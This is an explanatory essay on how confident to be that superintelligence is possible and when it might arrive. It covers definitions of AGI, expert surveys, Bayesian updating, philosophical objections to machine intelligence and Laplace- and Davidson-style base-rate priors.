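# How confident to be about superintelligence and surprising machine capabilities

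## What is being asked, and what a credence is made of

Superintelligence usually means a machine that greatly outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Some governments, companies and individuals have plans that depend on whether and when anyone will build one. They also have to decide what to believe when a laboratory or newspaper reports that a machine has done something nobody expected. No proof settles either question, but a person can have a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a branch of philosophy that studies the norms for credences, especially how they should change with new evidence.

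### Three claims that people run together

Someone who "believes in superintelligence" may mean that a superintelligent machine is possible in principle, that somebody will build one by a given date, or that a particular report of a surprising machine ability is true. Each claim needs its own credence, and these credences can reasonably differ a lot.

Possibility asks the least. It requires only that nothing in physics or logic rules the machine out, however long it takes and whether or not anybody ever pays for it. Few researchers seem to deny it, at least for the lesser case of a machine about as capable as a person. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) only 3.9% of them answered that such a machine cannot be built. (That is about four people in a small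 media poll, so the figure is rough.)

Whether a capability arrives by a given date also depends on funding, engineering, the absence of a war or a ban, and enough time. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave his credences for "transformative AI", by which he meant roughly systems able to automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He gave it more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His credences for 2036 and 2100 differ by more than a factor of five, though he based them on the same evidence.

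A report of a surprising machine capability should be judged on its own details. In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents on it, drew wide public attention. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, that security researchers then found exposed databases and discovered that humans had directed most of the activity. A reader could have been nearly certain that superintelligence is possible and still have thought it unlikely that the agents were acting on their own. Learning that humans had directed most of the activity gave that reader hardly any reason to be less confident that superintelligence is possible.

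Logic does tie some of these credences together. Any future in which somebody builds a superintelligence by 2035 is also a future in which somebody has built one by 2100, and nobody can build what is impossible. Hence, for any one person:

credence (by 2035) ≤ credence (by 2100) ≤ credence (possible)

Anyone who gives a 30% chance to superintelligence arriving by 2035 and a 20% chance to it arriving by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever the evidence, because anything that arrives by 2035 has also arrived by 2100. But the credence in the broader claim only sets a maximum for the credence in the narrower one. Someone can coherently be 99% confident that superintelligence is possible and give a 1% chance to it arriving by 2100, or give 99% to both.

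The ceilings also catch a common misreading of published forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that human-level AI exists. *If* that happened, the median expert put a 25% chance on it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. It is tempting to read this as "50% by 2050". But the 50% applies only inside the 80%, so the overall figure is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, with about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. (These products are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not in general give the median of the products.)

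### What the words cover

Under the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence is a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". He also allows for a looser, "domain-specific" superintelligence. *AI as IA* (2025) gives as examples Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Under this looser definition, the right credence is 100%, because superintelligence has existed for almost thirty years. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to outperform collective human expertise and not just every individual expert. Any system that meets a stricter definition also meets a looser one, so a person's credence in the stricter version should never be higher than their credence in the looser version for the same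 date.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the vaguer term. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Its core meaning is a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but almost everyone who uses the term specifies the details differently. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", one of many definitions collected in *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The same paper cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed between themselves on another test, which was whether systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that agreement, a credence in AGI is largely a credence about a company's profits. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point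 out in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose measuring AGI against a well-educated adult. They split human cognition into ten broad abilities, following a standard theory from psychometrics, give each a weight of 10%, and adapt the tests psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. This measure is much more definite than the usual talk about AGI, but the total depends on the equal weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% and still be crippled by something like amnesia. So even with this measure, how close AGI is depends on which gaps count.

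Surveys mostly use a third term, high-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used a much stricter definition, under which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest round of the same survey series.

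| Term and source | What the machines must be able to do | Year by which respondents put the chance at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom, asked 2012–13) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues, asked 2023) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues, asked 2023) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
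| High-level machine intelligence (Portfolio, asked December 2024) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Full automation of labor (Portfolio, asked December 2024) | Every occupation | 2098 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, asked April–May 2026) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 at all |

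The rows differ in who answered and when, so most comparisons between them prove little. Comparisons within a single survey are cleaner. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply would seem to do every occupation better and more cheaply too, yet the expected dates for the two were, surprisingly, 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 in the latest round. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They mention that the two sets of questions were introduced differently, with respondents considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they came to full automation. The claims "experts expect it in the 2040s" and "experts expect it around 2100" may therefore come from the same experts.

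A loose definition can lead researchers to say that AGI already exists. The Cybernews poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in its training, and 22.3% of the researchers gave that answer. Other disagreements come from confusing the machine with its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. On their account, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

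AGI and superintelligence need separate probabilities too, because someone can expect AGI by 2040 without expecting superintelligence by 2042. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, and then to say how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

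An anomalous capability is a measured or reported machine ability to which the accepted understanding of the time gave a low probability. An impressive result is not anomalous if people expected it. For example, the research group METR measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026 the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the previous record. The Forecasting Research Institute was collecting forecasts of the 80% record at the time, and its experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The Mythos result came early in the year, but it was within the range that informed people already expected.

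### How evidence moves a credence

The credence a person holds before seeing some piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule connects the three, and it is simplest in its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists among the basic rules of evidential support:

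posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose a laboratory announces that its model can do something most specialists thought years away, and a careful outsider starts with a credence of 1% that the claim is true. An independent team then repeats the test and gets the same result. Suppose a matching result would occur 80% of the time if the ability were real and 4% of the time if it were not (perhaps because of a leaked answer key or a flaw that both teams missed). The likelihood ratio is 80 / 4 = 20. Multiplying the original odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20 / (20 + 99), or about 17%.

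Among 10,000 announcements of this kind, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. The repeat succeeds for 80 of the true ones and 396 of the false ones, so only 80 of the 476 announcements that pass are true, or about 17%. Many people wrongly expect a figure nearer 95%. The repeat is good evidence, and it multiplies the credence by almost seventeen, but the credence started at only 1%.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 400:99, or about 80%. Ten newspapers that repeat one press release are not independent. They amount to roughly one piece of evidence, because the other nine would have printed the story whether or not it was true. Contrary evidence also multiplies the odds, but by a number below one. If a test fails after only the first piece of evidence, and failure is five times as likely when the ability is not real, the odds fall from 20:99 to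 4:99 and the credence falls to about 4%.

The prior matters just as much. The same likelihood ratio of 20 raises a prior of 10% to 69%, one of 0.1% to about 2%, and one of one in a million (a figure of the kind that writers disputed in 2015) to one in 50,000. The feeling that a claim is "too wild" can therefore serve as a low prior. Karnofsky suggests that this reaction usually rests on some simple way of looking at things that makes the claim very unlikely. For example, if a founder promises that her startup will be the next Google, the prior is tiny because nearly all startups fall far short of that. The next step is to ask what sets this startup apart. Someone who stops at the prior has skipped half the calculation, and so has someone who is impressed by the founder's demonstration and never asks how many failed startups had one just as good.

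### How to tell good credences from bad ones

A single outcome rarely shows that a credence was wrong, since things with a 17% chance happen about one time in six. But we can check a person's credences across many claims. They are well calibrated if the claims they call 20% likely turn out true about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Calibration alone is a low bar, because a forecaster can meet it by giving every claim the same probability, the average rate at which the claims prove true. The Brier score also rewards giving true claims higher probabilities than false ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

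If two of ten reports of surprising abilities prove true, a cautious forecaster who gives every report 20% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. A flat sceptic who gives each 0% scores 0.20, and an enthusiast who gives each 100% scores 0.80. A forecaster who looks into the details, and gives 80% to the two true reports and 5% to the others, scores 0.01. Believing everything scores worse than believing nothing here only because most of the reports were false; with eight true reports out of ten, the sceptic and the enthusiast would swap scores. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between extreme forecasts, such as 1% and one in a million, although the second is a claim ten thousand times stronger.

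Nobody has a forecasting score on superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and a credence for 2100 cannot be scored for decades. Forecasters can only build a record on nearer questions, such as METR's task lengths at the end of a given year, and we can only guess how far skill at those carries over to superintelligence.

A credence therefore has to be built from several inputs. Arguments about whether superintelligence is possible limit how high it can go. Base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened before, supply a prior. Measured progress then shifts that prior, as do the opinions of experts, forecasters and insiders, weighted by how past predictions about AI have turned out. Judging a report of a surprising ability also requires understanding why capabilities surprise people and testing the report itself.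 Finally, uncertainty about the whole calculation affects how extreme a number anyone can justify and whether a range would be more honest.

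## Arguments that superintelligence is possible, and arguments that it is not

Because the credence that superintelligence is possible caps every credence about dates, it matters whether the arguments for and against possibility are any good.

### From brains to machines

The case that superintelligence is possible starts with the human brain, a physical system that produces intelligence, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Unless human intelligence depends on something outside physics, at least one kind of physical object can do what people do, and it would be odd if no other kind could. This doesn't show that a digital computer could, and some of the objections below are about whether one can.

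Nothing suggests, either, that the human brain is the best that physics allows. It evolved under constraints that engineers don't face: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the body has to find enough food to run the brain. In chess and Go, machines passed the best human players and went on improving, so human play was not the ceiling there. (Two board games are weak evidence about "virtually all domains", of course.)

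Machines also have some physical advantages over brains. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. One neuron firing can do much more than one processor cycle, so a machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster. Software, unlike a human engineer, can also be copied. If a machine did an engineer's job exactly as well as the engineer but ten times as fast, and its owner could afford to run 1,000 copies, the copies would do 10,000 engineer-years of work every year.

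More speed and more copies do not remove every limit on what a machine can do. A million fast chimpanzees would not prove a theorem, and some work has to wait for an experiment to finish. So an argument from copying shows that one human-level machine could become something like a very large, very fast research institute. Whether that counts as superintelligence depends on the definition, but it would outperform any individual person at many tasks.

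### Good's explosion and Chalmers's premises

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument that machines could go beyond human-level intelligence. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

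David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. People will build AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, then within decades there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, then within decades there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

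Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer, and that a good enough emulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so it would be surprising if engineers, who do plan, could never produce it. For the second premise, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve, such as a learning program, and that improving the method would produce AI+. Brain emulation might not be such a method, because someone could copy a brain without learning how to make a better one. The third premise is Good's claim that AI+ would be better than people at designing AI, and so would each generation after it.

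All three premises come with the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean whatever prevents intelligent systems from *using* their ability to design other intelligent systems. If the term covered anything that stops AI from arriving, the argument would amount to the claim that AI will arrive unless something stops it. Prinz (2013), in a commentary on the paper, gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples of defeaters. A war or an international ban would also count, but a hard limit on intelligence just above the human level would not, because it would make the third premise false.

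The timetable is also cautious. Prinz observes that steps of centuries and then decades could put AI++ beyond the lifetime of anyone alive today. Chalmers gave human-level AI before 2100 a probability of somewhat over one half, and later, in a reply to 26 commentaries, defended little more than the view that people should take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.

Three plausible premises can still give an uncertain conclusion. If someone gives the first premise 90%, the second 90% given the first, and the third 80% given both, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. That 65% is a credence only in Chalmers's route to superintelligence. People might also build a superintelligence slowly, by their own efforts, without an explosion. So the credence that superintelligence is possible should be higher than the credence in the three premises, and probably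 a lot higher.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The definitions above partly answer this complaint, but they compare systems by how intelligent they are, which assumes that intelligence comes in amounts. Some critics dispute that assumption, and their objection comes last below.

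### Objections from the limits of computers

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer could hold a perfect conversation in Chinese without understanding a word of it. This famous objection should hardly change how confident we are about machine capabilities. Even if Searle was right, a machine that cured diseases and won every court case without understanding anything would still be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which is about performance.

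The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), that no computer is equivalent to a human mathematician. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, can do basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list, then there is a true sentence of arithmetic that the system can't prove. For a system F, the sentence amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Lucas argued that any computer is equivalent to some such system F, and that a human mathematician can see that F's sentence is true even though F can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument at length in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

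The usual reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that the mathematician can't do what Lucas says. The mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then F's sentence is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody has shown that people could know this about a system complicated enough to capture everything a human mathematician can prove. Lucas's argument also assumes a machine that never contradicts itself, but a computer can make mistakes and then fix them, as human mathematicians do.

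I think the reply succeeds, but it's worth asking what would follow if it didn't.

Penrose attributed mathematical insight to physical processes in the brain that, he argued, no computer can simulate. If he were right, someone might still build a machine that uses the same physics, so superintelligent machines would remain possible. Digital computers would lack one kind of mathematical insight but might still outperform people at nearly everything else. Even a sound version of the argument should therefore only modestly lower confidence in superintelligence, unless the definition requires outperforming people in every domain.

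A newer objection uses complexity theory, the study of how the effort needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any machine-learning method and has examples of what people do in different situations. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, but it only has to do slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do this in general unless efficient methods also exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

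Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof covers methods that must work for practically any pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns with no useful structure, but human behaviour is one particular pattern, and a learning method may happen to suit it. Similarly, nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest tour through every possible set of cities, yet programs have found the shortest tour through particular sets of tens of thousands. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that a given learning system picks up easily.

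Language models also pose a problem for applying the theorem more widely, because they learn from human text and already continue it far better than chance. A defender can fairly answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows, so success on short or simple situations proves little about complicated ones. But the theorem alone doesn't establish where the difficulty becomes serious, and that might be well past the human level.

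Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so their conclusion is about present methods, not whether superintelligence is possible. It is also about machines that behave like people, and a superintelligence needn't behave like a person, just as chess programs don't play like grandmasters. If the proof did apply to real human behaviour, it should make us much less confident in forecast dates that depend on training ever larger models on human data. Someone who gives superintelligence by 2040 a 30% chance might reasonably drop to a few per cent and still be 95% sure that it is possible.

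In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the much stronger claim that no computer will ever have general intelligence, regardless of its speed or the method used. They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, whose parts keep changing how they affect one another. In their view, computers can only run mathematical models, and mathematics has no models of such systems that are accurate enough to reproduce what they do.

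Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weak where it moves from modelling a brain to matching its abilities. Aircraft can fly even though they are not models of birds. Even an emulated brain would not have to predict what a particular person will do next. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day three months from now, but a computer can simulate realistic weather. Similarly, a program could act like a competent person without matching any actual person. Landgrebe and Smith also applied their reasoning to conversation in ordinary language, and chatbots have since become much better at it than one would expect from their argument.

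If Landgrebe and Smith were right, though, the probability that a computer could be superintelligent should fall almost to zero, and so should the probability of one arriving by any given date. Their objection is therefore the most consequential of these, and even a small chance that it is sound matters. Someone who would otherwise be 99% sure that superintelligent computers are possible, but who gives the objection a 5% chance of being sound, should be about 94% sure (0.95 × 99%).

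### Diminishing returns

Good's argument assumes that better designers keep producing substantially better designs. In the philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that this assumption is scientifically implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to accept it.

One of his reasons is that good ideas tend to get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Another reason is that a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part. If an AI designs chips in an afternoon but a factory needs three months to make them, designing them instantly would save only an afternoon. Energy and materials run short too, and large increases in computing power have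 often produced much smaller improvements in performance.

Suppose each generation of AI designs the next, and the first redesign improves research ability by 10%. How capable later generations become depends heavily on the returns to further redesigns.

| Gain from each redesign | Ability after 10 redesigns | Ability after 100 redesigns | Eventual limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10% | 2.6 times the start | About 13,800 times | None |
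| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the redesign) | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | None, but doubling takes more than 600 redesigns |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (half the previous gain) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | About 1.21 times |

In all three cases, every generation is better than the one before it, and Good's argument gives a reason to expect that much. But it gives no reason to expect the first row rather than the third. Thorstad has therefore found a real gap, because Chalmers's third premise requires gains that don't shrink too quickly.

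Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. Chips improved exponentially for decades even as ideas got harder to find, because the industry kept hiring more researchers. If AI systems do the research, each improvement also increases research capacity, since the same computers can run more or better AI researchers. An explosion depends on whether that capacity grows faster than the problems get harder. This is an empirical question, and people can look for evidence in AI laboratories, where AI already does some of the research.

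Thorstad argues against a *fast* rise to superintelligence through self-improvement. If his critique is sound, it barely affects whether superintelligence is possible, because people could still build it slowly, but it could greatly affect estimates of when it will arrive. For example, someone might give a 30% chance to superintelligence by 2045, with 20% from an intelligence explosion and 10% from paths without one. If they learned for certain that no explosion would happen by then, they would be left with 10% out of 80%, or 12.5%. Someone whose 30% came entirely from ordinary progress would have no reason to lower their estimate.

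### Whether intelligence is a single scale

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls most scenarios of AI doom preposterous. He first argues that their supporters wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others. He adds that it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, so no amount of cleverness will make it omniscient.

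The letter answered the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had challenged Pinker to a public debate. In his 2026 reply, Alexander says his argument needs nothing so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence.

He also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human. The parody's argument is that size is not a single quantity, since people can be tall and thin or short and fat, and a snake is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person, and "bigger" is vague only when two things are close in size.

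The parody works because a cruise ship is larger than a person by every reasonable measure of size. Suppose three systems are scored on mathematics and on planning. The first scores 90 and 20, the second 50 and 50, and the third 95 and 60. Whether the first is more intelligent than the second depends on how much each skill counts, but the third is better than both, whatever the weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes something like this third case, a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, so it doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers similarly shows in his 2010 paper that the explosion argument can do without "intelligence" altogether, provided that some ability helps its owner build systems with more of that same ability.

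Pinker's objection therefore does little to show that superintelligence is impossible, but it is a stronger objection to predictions that extrapolate from a trend. Alexander's series has the same gap as Good's, because each model can be better than the last without the series ever reaching a given level, as in the bottom row of the table above. Alexander partly accepts this. He expects progress to level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so just below the human level. This is a good answer to someone who claims to know that progress will stop there, but it doesn't show that present methods will carry AI past the human level.

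In humans, scores on mental tests of all kinds are positively correlated, and psychologists call the common factor behind them *g*. Alexander points to studies that found similar factors in rats and other animals, and to a study of language models by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They collected many models' scores on a range of benchmarks and looked for the single combination that best captured the differences between models. That combination accounted for about 80% of the variance. If eight benchmarks were all equally correlated with one another, each pair would need a correlation of about 0.77 for one factor to account for that much of their variance.

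Alexander overstates the result when he says that the factor explains about 80% of the variance on any benchmark. That figure is for the whole set of benchmarks, and the factor may explain much less of the variance on a particular one. We should also expect a common factor if developers make newer models bigger and train them on more data, because that improves most scores together. The factor measures how models compare with other models. People might have a very different profile of strengths, in which case it would not put humans and machines on one scale. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Richard Hanania raised a similar worry when he asked Pinker by email whether talk of *g* misleads people into imagining a single scale for all species and machines.

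The remaining 20% could also include something important, as could abilities that the benchmarks don't test. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory, which shows that one ability can stand still while others improve. Alexander responds to this kind of unevenness by arguing that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually become better than people even at what it does relatively badly. That may be true, but it could take a long time if a weak ability isn't improving at all.

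The common factor affects how confident we should be because a strict definition of superintelligence requires many abilities at once. Suppose it requires ten, each with an 80% chance of being superhuman by some date. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are superhuman by then is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 80%. The benchmark finding is some reason to choose a figure above 11%, though correlations between today's models are only a rough guide to whether the last few missing abilities will arrive together. Pinker's view is a reason to stay closer to 11%. If he is right, we should be less confident that superintelligence will arrive by any given date, especially under the strictest definitions.

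Unevenness also makes single examples hard to interpret. Pinker had a similar exchange in 2022 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, about whether larger language models could one day do all human intellectual work. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and his allies were more impressed by its blunders. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper that also rejects the single scale, neither kind of example is strong evidence of a system's general ability. A very capable system may fail at something that looks obvious to a person, and an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities beyond it.

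Pinker's point about observation and experiment holds for any machine, however intelligent. No machine can work out the results of a drug trial that nobody has run. But human scientists face the same limit, and a machine could beat them by choosing better experiments or learning more from the results. Having to wait for experiments is a reason to expect slower progress in medicine than in mathematics, and so to expect any superintelligence that has to excel at both to arrive later.

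## Starting from base rates

The arguments about possibility set an upper limit on any credence about dates, but they don't provide a starting estimate below that limit. The usual starting point is a base rate. If 3 of the last 100 drugs of some type reached the market, the estimate for the next one starts at about 3%. Nobody has ever built AGI, so the same calculation gives 0%, however many attempts there have been. It would also have given every successful invention a 0% chance before it first worked, so the simple count needs a correction.

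### A chance for something that has never happened

The classic correction is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose each year of AI research is a trial with the same unknown chance, p, of producing AGI, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

Picture p as a random number between 0 and 1. Picture each year as another random number, drawn separately, and say that a year succeeds if its number is below p. The first n years all fail exactly when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is as likely as any other to be the smallest, so:

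chance that the first n years all fail = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance that the first n + 1 years all fail is 1 / (n + 2). Dividing this by the chance for n years gives (n + 1) / (n + 2), the chance that the next year fails after n failures. What remains is the chance that it succeeds:

chance of success next year, after n failures = 1 / (n + 2)

It is as if, before the real trials began, somebody had already seen one success and one failure.

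Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives 64 failed years by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI in 2021 at 1/66. Under the same rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 1/65 and the chance of 80 is 1/81, so the chance of no AGI from 2021 through the end of 2036 is 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

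In 1956, the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance (10/11) within ten years, even though people already knew that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which shouldn't matter. The chance of AGI within ten years becomes 99% (120/121) if a trial is a month and 83% (5/6) if it is two years.

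Both problems come from the initial guess of 50%. Under Laplace's rule, only past failures lower the estimate, so it is far too optimistic until many failures have accumulated, and still too optimistic afterwards. People make a similar mistake when they say that something that has lasted a month will probably last about another month. For a new building, that prediction ignores what they already know about how long buildings last.

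### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) kept Laplace's method but replaced the initial guess. Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI in the usual way, but added the condition that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work.

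His main input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the very first trial. For calendar years he chose 1/300. It is as if somebody had seen one success and 299 failures before 1956, so after n real failures the chance for the next year is 1 / (300 + n). At the end of 2020 that was 1/364. The chance of failing in every one of the next 16 years is then

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

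because everything else cancels. So the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there have been n failures so far, the chance of success within the next k years is k / (N + n − 1 + k). With N = 2, this again gives Laplace's 20%. With N = 300, it gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research and a 50% chance in the first 299. Those would have been much more sensible estimates in 1956.

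The 64 years of failure hardly matter in this calculation. They lowered the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, and if Davidson had ignored them, the answer would have been about 5% instead of 4%. That people have been trying since the 1950s is therefore a weak argument against AGI soon if you always expected it to be hard. It is a strong argument against an optimist, because someone who gave AGI a 1 in 10 chance each year in 1956 should have lowered that estimate to 1 in 74 by the end of 2020.

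1956 may be the wrong year to start counting from. Starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, gives an estimate of 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age contained very little technological progress, so it would be odd to count it as a full trial at building AGI. Davidson also tried weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. This reduced the seven thousand years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials and gave an estimate of about 3%.

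The model also makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI, which is silly, since AGI presumably needs several breakthroughs and nobody could have made them all by then. Davidson tried versions in which researchers have to solve several independent problems. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%, these versions moved probability from the early decades to the later ones and raised the estimate for 2036 to between 5% and 7%. These versions include no assumption about how many problems remain. Someone who knew that three hard, independent problems were still completely unsolved would get a much lower number, but the person in isolation has no such knowledge of the state of AI.

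Counting calendar years also leaves out how much work people do in each one. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He set the new first-trial probability so that the formula would give the same answers as before for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimated that AI was growing at about 11% a year. A year at that rate contains roughly two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year at 4.3%, so the 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 years at 4.3%, and the next 16 as about 40. The formula now gives 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%.

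He also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. That amount was doubling quickly, and each doubling contains about 70 trials. This gave a central estimate of 15%, the least reliable of the three figures because it relies partly on guesses about how much computation a growing brain or the whole of evolution performed.

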